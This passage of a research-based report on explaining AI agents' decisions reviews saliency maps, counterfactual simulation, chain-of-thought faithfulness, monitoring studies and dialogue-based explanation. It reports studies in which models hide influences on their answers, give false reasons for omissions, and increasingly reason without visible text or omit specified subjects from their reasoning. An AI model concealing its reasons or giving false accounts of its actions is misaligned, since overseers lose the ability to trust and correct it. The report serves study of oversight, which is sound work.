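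Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the researchers had not mentioned possible cues, the median rating for a model that relied on such a cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model.

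When the researchers did warn people, the median fell to 2 for those using TCAV, a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, but stayed at 3 for those using attribution maps. The students who noticed that the wolf classifier relied on snow had an easier task, because snow is easy to see and name.

### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Researchers often use saliency maps of the screen to explain reinforcement-learning agents that play video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used these maps to make claims about an agent. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional experimental evidence.

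Some claims were hard to test. One paper claimed that an agent in a submarine game had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. They recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: object X is salient, so the agent has learned to recognize Y, which results in behaviour Z.

They then tested three claims of this form on agents they had trained themselves. They used Toybox, a version of Atari games in which researchers can change the game's state, for example by moving a wall. The game then draws the screen as usual, which avoids the unnatural images that result from blurring or covering pixels. They repeated each test with three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, on blurring, and on masking whole objects.

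In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the valuable bricks at the top. Saliency maps were bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognize tunnels and aim at them. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

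Saliency therefore depended on location, and the general claim about tunnels failed. The agent might still aim at tunnels in some places, since the experiment measured the map's brightness, not where the agent sent the ball.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man, and the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers hypothesized that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, they changed the displayed number in four ways: they reset it to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward to varying degrees, often because it died early, so the displayed score evidently affected its play.

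But the maps hardly changed. For the object-based maps, the correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, while its table shows that all but one were significant, but they are weak either way. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or how badly it would play if the score changed.

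In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object-based maps showed no consistent pattern, but in blur-based maps all five enemies were slightly brighter when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies. In the blur-based maps, only one enemy still showed a clear correlation in the expected direction, of −0.13. Distance had little or no effect on saliency, so the hypothesis failed.

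Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it on their own. Their experiments showed that plausible interpretations of these maps can fail, but covered only two games and one type of agent, so how often this happens is unknown. Of the 46 published claims, 43 had no evidence beyond the map and the observed behaviour.

### Predicting an agent's goal

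Saliency maps remained popular. Saulières lists 32 works on them for reinforcement-learning agents, and most of the experiments still use Atari games. Later studies have more often examined whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to pick each agent's goal. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

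| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

Only the video clearly beat guessing for every goal. The reward forecast worked well only for the agent that tried to lose a life, because that was the only agent with negative rewards. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

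People did not realize how badly they were doing. They felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers based on saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. When they saw a description of the next action, 21% of their "very confident" answers were correct. Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies with other tasks also found poor performance and high confidence. Their own study asked each person only four questions per explanation, and some participants found the task confusing.

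The saliency maps may have been faithful despite their low score, because a map can correctly show what influenced the next action without revealing the agent's long-term goal. The video did best although it showed only what the agent does, not why. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* separates the information that guides an agent from the information that helps others predict its results. For example, an agent might follow the direction on a road sign and ignore the distance, while an observer could use the distance to predict how well the agent will do.

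The question participants are asked also limits which explanations a study can compare. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that asking people to predict the agent's next action rules out explanations that mention that action. Similarly, asking about the agent's goal rules out a full description of the goal.

### Building an explanation from what-if questions

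Atrey and colleagues had to think of each change to the game themselves. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a method in which a language model chooses the changes and a simulator works out the results. Gyevnár and colleagues tested it on self-driving cars.

1. A user asks a question, such as why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The language model receives the question and a description of the scene.
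2. The model sends the simulator a command. It can add or remove a vehicle, make a vehicle act differently from a chosen moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing.
3. The simulator runs the scene and returns the result, including how the change affected goals such as safety and speed.
4. The model writes a provisional explanation, then sends another command or stops. The limit is ten rounds.
5. The model combines the results into a final explanation.

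In one scene, vehicle 0 changed lanes after vehicle 1 cut in front of it and slowed down to turn right. When the simulator removed vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. When the simulator kept vehicle 1 and forced vehicle 0 to stay in its lane, vehicle 0 had to slow down. AXIS therefore correctly gave vehicle 1 as the reason for the lane change. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

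The evaluation used ten scenes and five language models. Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, took the place of human participants. It rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against one written by the researchers. It also used each explanation it rated to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. The table compares each model's results with and without AXIS.

| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
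|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. AXIS improved the correctness rating for every model and goal prediction for four models, but next-action prediction got worse for three.

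The gains are less certain than they look. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so a rise of 14 points would mean three more correct answers. The researchers also used the AXIS explanation from the round Claude rated highest, while the explanations written without the simulator had no rounds to choose from. Part of the improvement may therefore come from picking the best of several attempts.

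AXIS did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden. The language models seemed to treat every driver as obeying the rules, so they never simulated one who broke them. As with the planted cues, a simulator can confirm only the causes that someone, or in this case a language model, selects for testing.

AXIS also needs a simulator that closely matches the real environment and how its agents behave. If simulated drivers brake earlier than real ones, AXIS might report that vehicle 0 had no reason to change lanes, and nothing in the explanation would reveal the mistake. Gyevnár and colleagues evaluated the method only on simulated traffic, so the effect of such errors is unmeasured. An airline can copy its booking system almost exactly and run the real agent in the copy, but it would still have to simulate the customer, and a simulated customer might notice a wrong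 booking that a real one would miss.

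## Asking an agent or another model to explain in words

Most people find a sentence easier to use than a table of attribution scores, and a language model will write one on request. The supervisor can get up to three written accounts of the airline agent's wrong note. The agent may have written out its reasoning before the note, it will answer if the supervisor asks about the note afterwards, and a second language model can read the log and write its own account. These accounts draw on different information, though they may all sound equally convincing.

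| Account | What could make it faithful | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the action | The model reads this text while producing the action, so the text can be part of the cause | Any influence the model did not write down |
| Self-explanation requested afterwards | The model can reread the record and may have learned something about its own tendencies | Anything about the original computation that it cannot recover or does not report |
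| A second model's account | Good evidence about the agent's behaviour, such as reruns or an accurate surrogate | Causes that left no mark in that evidence |

### Reasoning written before an action

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. When the airline agent writes its note, that text includes its chain of thought. The chain of thought can therefore affect the note, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

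Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this effect on three open-weight models. They asked the models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a reason at the start of the model's reasoning for leaving out an item it almost always named, such as Einstein. The expected item appeared in more than 99% of the lists without the insertion and in between 7% and 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason.

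A model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still leave out other influences. Researchers look for omissions by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an answer suggested by an expert changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

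Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

Young scored the same cases a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and sending the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

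| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
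| Someone had obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The phrase search counted any remark about what the professor believed, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor and write that it worked out the answer independently, while still following the hint.

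The acknowledgment rate also depends on the test conditions, so an airline can't look up a single rate for its agent. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. Another study that Young cites tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

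These tests may also overstate how complete the reasoning is. A hint in words is easy to mention, but the airline agent may have been influenced by the order in which it fetched two records. Young included a hint based on order, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the main comparison because the scoring procedures checked for references to text.

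A cue that suggests an answer can also make the written steps less important. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares 100 questions with and without a cue and reports that far fewer reasoning steps affected the model's answer when the cue was present. This happened even for the 37 questions on which the model already gave the suggested answer without the cue. The reasoning may still look like a derivation when the answer no longer depends on most of it.

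### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an agent's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, accept that the text is incomplete but argue that it can still be very informative, especially on hard tasks. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so to solve a problem with many dependent steps, the model may have to write down intermediate results, which let a reader see part of the actual work.

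OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and did better still when models reasoned for longer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring the chain of thought alongside other safeguards, but acknowledge that this misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

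However, a model that needs to write out its steps may not need to write out its reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes monitoring for process (the steps a model took) from monitoring for influence (why it gave an answer). If the airline agent has to work out a refund from several fare rules, its reasoning will probably show the calculation but may not show why the agent started from the May booking. Copying an identifier into a note is also so easy that the agent may not need any written reasoning. The argument from difficulty therefore gives the supervisor little help with this error.

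Models can also do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tests new models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

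OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the first trend to better pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the second to reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. If these trends continue, a short or uneventful chain of thought will become weaker evidence that nothing else influenced an action.

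The supervisor may not have the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the raw text, and that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary can leave out a sentence that matters, such as a remark about which record the agent opened last.

### Asking the agent afterwards

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's answer to a question like the supervisor's doesn't explain how the model produced its earlier output.

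1. A model produces an output. Someone asks why, and it produces a statement in reply.
2. It generates the statement in the same way as the output, by predicting one token after another.
3. A real account of the mechanism would have to draw on facts such as the weights and activations involved in the original output.
4. The model cannot consult those facts while it writes the statement, so the statement cannot reflect them.

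Sarkar concludes that such statements are "outputs like any other". The same is true when a user asks for the answer and the explanation together. He calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. LIME's scores, by contrast, have a definite connection to the model's behaviour.

The argument is right that nothing in this procedure makes the statement match the original process, but step 4 is too strong. In current language models, the computation for each new token can use intermediate results computed from the earlier text, so if the original conversation is still in the input, some information about how the model processed it is available. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model can put that information into words.

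A self-explanation can also be true without any special access. The airline agent could reread its log, notice that the wrong identifier came from the last record it fetched, and correctly suggest that the order of the records misled it. Another language model could infer the same thing from the log.

Some evidence suggests that models have a degree of self-knowledge. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Sarkar mentions a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues in which models' own feature attributions performed about as well as LIME's. But a model can learn that it tends to fail at a certain kind of question without being able to identify what caused any particular failure. Matching LIME is also a modest achievement, since LIME's own scores can change with its settings.

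Hao and colleagues tested whether models report a cause that is known to have affected the answer. They inserted a reason for leaving an expected item off a list into the model's reasoning, then asked the model why the item was missing. Some reasons were plausible, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. They counted a model as disclosing the reason only if it stated the reason and presented it as its own.

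| Model | Disclosed a plausible reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Otherwise the models tended to give respectable reasons unrelated to the inserted one, such as wanting scientists from a variety of fields.

Some of these rates may be too low. In one place the paper describes asking the question only when the item was missing, and in another it describes asking after all 30,000 answers. With a plausible reason, 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists still included the item, so those lists had no omission to explain. If the 35.3% includes them, the rate among lists that omitted the item could be as high as 63%. The same correction leaves every rate for extreme reasons at or below 20%.

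Lack of access cannot explain the gap between the two columns, because the researchers inserted both kinds of reason in the same place. Qwen3-235B still disclosed the plausible ones four times as often. Developers train models to avoid hateful statements, which may make a model unlikely to claim a hateful reason as its own. Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, and found that internal activity associated with deception and flattery rose when the models gave false reasons. This correlation does not establish that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

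Young found a similar gap between what models write in their reasoning and what they tell the user. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Nobody had asked these models to list their influences in the final answer, so the omission may just reflect the usual style of a short answer. Still, a user who sees only the agent's reply could miss an influence that is visible in the reasoning text.

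If the raw reasoning exists, the supervisor should therefore read it before asking the agent anything. A later answer is most useful when it suggests something to test. If the agent says that it copied the identifier from the last record it fetched, the supervisor can check this by rerunning the step, whether or not the model had any insight into itself. The agent's original reply, that the customer had confirmed the cancellation, gives the supervisor nothing like this to test. Sarkar also considers such statements useful for prompting people to think critically about an output, as long as the software does not present them as explanations of that output.

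### Asking a second model

A second model has no more access to the agent's internals than the supervisor does. If it reads only the log, it can detect that the note combines June dates with a May identifier, but any reason it gives is a guess. Models readily make such guesses, as some did when they named the origin of a fault that could not be determined from the logs. A second model's explanation can be more faithful if someone first collects evidence about how the agent behaves and gives it to the model.

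Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, do this with a decision tree. Their main test is a simulated search for disaster victims in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims. The method has three steps.

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree learns from what the agent does in the states that either of them reaches.
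2. For the action in question, follow the tree from top to bottom and list the conditions it checks, such as whether room (3, 4) contains rubble.
3. Translate the list into sentences and give it to a language model, together with the action, a description of the game and some sample explanations. The language model writes the final explanation.

The tree is a surrogate, so the explanation is only as accurate as the tree's imitation of the agent. In the rescue game, the trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time. In Pacman and in BabyAI, a game about finding objects, they matched it 78% and 75% of the time. The system gives no explanation when the tree and the agent disagree, which avoids obvious errors. But a tree can choose the same action as the agent for a different reason. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the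 first version of the work, describes the path through the tree as rules the agent "may have reasoned with".

The language model also interprets the path. Its instructions include the assumption that if an important fact is missing from the path, the agent may not have considered it. When a user in one example asks why the medic ignored a victim in a nearby room, the language model suggests that either the observation failed to record the victim or the medic did not take the victim into account. The medic may also have considered the victim, and the tree may have reproduced the same choice without checking that room.

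The researchers could check the explanations because they had programmed the agents' strategies. Search agents explored every room before helping anyone, Rescue agents cleared rubble and treated victims as they found them, and Fixed agents followed a set route. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations identified the strategy. The first two rows cover situations in which Search and Rescue agents would make the same move.

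| Agent's strategy | Given the tree's path | Given examples of the agent's past actions | Given neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was acting sensibly by helping victims promptly. This assumption led to the right explanation for agents that did act sensibly, but almost never for the others. Investigators usually want an explanation because an agent has done something strange, which is when the assumption is most likely to be wrong.

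The path also reduced hallucinations, meaning invented facts or faulty reasoning. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found them in 0% to 15% of explanations based on the path, depending on the agent's strategy and situation. Without any information about the agent's behaviour, the rate was 12% to 60%. Giving GPT-4 examples of past actions sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no information, because it was more cautious when it had none.

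These tests show that information about an agent's actual behaviour can correct a language model's assumptions. But the programmed strategies were simple, and a tree may be worse at imitating an agent that learned a complicated policy by trial and error.

#### Whether the explanations helped people

In the 2025 study, 29 people, mostly college students, watched an agent move and predicted its next action, first without an explanation and then with one. They predicted better with explanations based on the tree's path. The paper reports odds ratios of 4, 14 and 18, where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, an odds ratio of 4 raises accuracy to 80%, and one of 14 to 93%.

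The explanations were compared with no explanation, an explanation based on past actions and a plain list of the tree's conditions. The main text and the appendix match the ratios to the comparisons differently. For example, the ratio for the comparison with no explanation is 4 in the main text and 14 in the appendix. All three differences are statistically significant, so the explanations helped, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

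Participants did about as well with these explanations as with ones written by a human expert. That comparison depends on only 16 cases in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not. The reported result corresponds to a 10 to 6 split of those cases, which are too few to rule out a real difference.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They did not significantly prefer path-based explanations to those based on past actions, although the path-based ones led to much better predictions. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent.

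Invented facts also made little difference to how helpful people found an explanation. They lowered the rating of path-based explanations in comparisons with the plain list, but not in comparisons with the human expert's explanations or those based on past actions. They did not significantly affect people's predictions. This may be because an explanation can get a room number wrong and still convey the agent's strategy.

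Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, because the passages that participants marked as wrong did not significantly match the real errors. But the estimate is very imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.6, where 1 would mean no connection, and the published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10, so the study does not rule out that people can spot the errors.

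Correct predictions do not prove that an explanation is faithful. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly predicted the fixed-route agent's next move 65% of the time from examples of past actions. It had detected that the agent kept moving north and south, but it never identified why the agent made the next move. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not describe the agent's real decision process, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose.

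A decision tree needs a structured list of facts, so it cannot directly imitate an airline agent that reads whole conversations. The supervisor can give the second model other evidence about the agent's behaviour, such as how often the May identifier appeared for each order of the records, much as AXIS gives its language model the results of simulations. The supervisor can then check each sentence of the second model's account against the reruns.

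## Asking follow-up questions instead of accepting one explanation

When the supervisor asked why the airline agent had cancelled the wrong booking, the agent replied that the customer had requested a cancellation and confirmed it. That explains why the agent cancelled a booking instead of leaving both in place, but the supervisor wanted to know why it cancelled the May booking instead of the June one. People can normally ask again when they get an answer to the wrong question, but a one-shot explanation doesn't allow follow-up questions.

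### What a single explanation has to guess

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things, from fields such as philosophy and psychology. One of its main findings is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected, which Miller calls the foil. They often leave the foil unstated, so anyone who prepares a single explanation in advance has to guess what it is.

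Stating the foil can also make the question easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that the explainer then needs to know only how the two cases differ, not every cause of the event. The customer's request, the airline's policy and the cancellation tool would all have been the same if the agent had cancelled the June booking, so none of them answers the supervisor's question. The answer has to be something that led the agent to use one identifier rather than the other.

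A single explanation also has a fixed level of detail. According to Miller, people rarely want the complete cause of an event and expect the explainer to select one or two causes. The right selection depends on who is asking. A developer needs to know which step put the May identifier in the agent's note, while the customer may only need to know that the airline mixed up the two trips.

Even a well-chosen explanation can fail because the reader misunderstands it. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, showed people heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of a photo that most affect an image classifier's output. Several participants thought the colours showed real heat, and one asked how the system could measure an animal's heat from a picture. The researchers had not expected this mistake and discovered it only because participants could ask questions.

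### How explanations work in conversation

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built a model of explanatory conversations from 398 real ones. These came from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and supreme court transcripts. The researchers labelled the parts of each conversation, for example as a why-question, an explanation or a counterargument, and looked for common sequences.

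In one model of explanation, a conversation starts with a question or an unprompted explanation. The explainer may ask for clarification before answering. The listener can then accept the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the conversation, in which the explainer can concede, argue back or explain further. People rarely disputed explanations in conversations with chatbots. They often disputed explanations from other people, except in the question-and-answer sessions.

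Madumal and colleagues tested the model with 14 people playing Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes. A software assistant used eye-tracking data to predict the opponent's next moves, and a hidden person put its predictions into words. Of 101 conversations, 96 followed the model. The hidden person was following the model's rules, which made a good fit more likely.

The test also didn't measure whether the explanations were true or whether players understood them. In one conversation, the assistant predicted that the opponent would build from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the assistant agreed, citing the opponent's gaze. The eye-tracking data may have changed, or the hidden person may have just given in. Either way, the conversation fits the model, and so would one with an AI agent that concedes every objection.

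### Four questions about the cancellation

Miller illustrates explanatory dialogue with an imaginary program that identifies spiders, beetles and other arthropods in pictures. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how the program counted the legs, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why it didn't choose octopus, which also has eight. The last question shows that the user didn't know the program could only choose between arthropods.

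The supervisor could question the cancellation in the same way. The rerun results in this table are invented.

| Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent cancel the May booking instead of the June one? | It copied the identifier from its note, which had the May identifier. | The log |
| Why did the note have the May identifier, when the agent had read both records correctly? | The agent may have used the last record it fetched. | A guess, from the agent or anyone else who reads the log |
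| Would the note have been right if the agent had fetched the June record last? | Usually. The note was wrong in 30 of 50 reruns with the May record last, and in 5 of 50 with the June record last. | New runs of the note-writing step |
| Why didn't the customer's confirmation catch the mistake? | The customer saw the June dates and a refund amount, but nothing that identified the May booking. | The log |

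Each answer leads to a more specific question. Asking about the confirmation corrects the supervisor's assumption that the customer agreed to cancel the booking that the agent cancelled. It also suggests taking the dates in the confirmation message from the booking system, using the identifier of the booking the agent is about to cancel, instead of from the agent's note. The customer would then see the May dates and could object, regardless of why the note was wrong.

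Five notes were wrong even with the June record last, so the order of the records isn't the only cause of the error. A single explanation that attributed the error to the order would be mostly right, but a developer who relied on it might fix the order and not look for other causes.

### Experiments on understanding

The strongest evidence that dialogue helps people understand a model comes from *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht et al., 2024). In the study, 200 people without specialist knowledge tried to learn how a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the available explanations. The other chose from preset questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and saw the answers in a chat window.

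Participants predicted the model's output for a set of cases before and after this learning phase. The two groups did about equally well at first, but the dialogue group did better afterwards. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the dialogue group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in how well they felt they understood the model.

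The dialogue group had no extra information, since the report contained the same answers. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that choosing questions made people think more carefully. Reading the answers one at a time may also have been easier than reading a long report, and the study can't separate these effects.

The result is also less secure because the analysis covered only 107 of the 200 people. The researchers removed those who did not finish, seemed inattentive, or rushed. One check used the reasons people gave in the final test, so the explanations themselves could have affected who was removed.

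People in the dialogue group who improved most asked more questions overall. They often began with the most important attributes and then asked what would happen if an attribute changed. Both the people who improved most and those who improved least rated the what-if answers as the least useful. These patterns don't prove that the what-if questions caused the improvement, because more motivated people may have asked more questions.

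#### Chatting with an expert

Zhang and colleagues studied free conversation instead of preset questions. Their 120 participants saw either LIME or Grad-CAM explanations of image classifiers. Grad-CAM makes heatmaps using the network's internals. Half the participants then chatted with a human expert they thought was an automated system. The other half spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations.

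Before and after this, participants tried to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. The classifiers gave identical answers for the five images shown, so participants had to choose using the explanations. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Explanation | Correct choices before and after chatting | Correct choices before and after rereading |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% |
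| Grad-CAM | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |

Of the participants' 397 questions, only 16 were about how to read the pictures. Many more were about basic ideas in machine learning or how the explanation methods worked, and some participants thought LIME was the classifier itself. A designer who added a colour key to prevent confusion would have missed most of these problems.

Chatting also raised people's trust in the explanation methods by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had chosen images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, and they did not test whether the extra trust was justified. The experiment therefore shows that conversation helps people use a good explanation, but not that it helps them recognize a bad one. One participant asked how anyone could be sure that the classifier and the explanation method followed the same logic. An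 expert can explain this problem, but has to test the classifier to find out whether the explanation is right.

In a follow-up, *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human expert with a chatbot. They divided 60 people between a chatbot they had trained for the purpose, an ordinary chatbot and rereading. The trained chatbot produced the largest gains in understanding and trust. As before, the explanations had been chosen to be informative. The researchers had used a filter to remove false statements from the chatbot's training conversations, but it classified only 79.5% of test statements correctly.

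### Experiments on catching mistakes

People who rely on an agent also need to notice when it is wrong. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge ten loan applications each. Participants first decided on their own whether an applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

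One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a chat with preset questions, a version of that chat that drew attention to the features behind the person's own first decision, or a free chat with an assistant built on GPT-4. The last two columns of the table cover cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| Help available | Final answers correct | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when it was right |
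|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Preset chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Preset chat about the person's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Language-model chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's prediction, including when it was wrong. The language-model chat had the worst result, even though people in that group spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for those who saw only predictions. This group was not in the study's registered plan, so the comparison is more exploratory than the others.

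Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Accepting more correct advice offset some of the harm from accepting wrong advice, and someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average. Over-reliance would do much more harm when the AI is usually worse than the person, or when the person's job is to catch its rare but serious errors.

The paper's abstract also reports that the chat gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, but the paper's tests do not support this. The preset chats and the dashboard did not differ significantly on any measure of understanding, and the language-model group did significantly worse than the others on the one objective measure. That measure compared the features people named as most important to their decisions with SHAP's ranking, so it depends on SHAP being right.

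He and colleagues suggest that explanations created an illusion of understanding. People who felt they understood the AI better tended to over-rely on it more, but this correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

#### Correcting a flawed model

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained a poor model to forecast hourly bicycle rentals; for example, it predicted higher demand at high wind speeds. All 42 participants saw plots of how each feature affected the model's forecasts, made their own forecasts and learned how accurate their own were. Some could ask a language-model assistant for help with the plots, while the others had fixed written guidance based on common questions. Participants then made new forecasts without this help.

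| Measure | Language-model chat | Fixed guidance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Areas of large error identified | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

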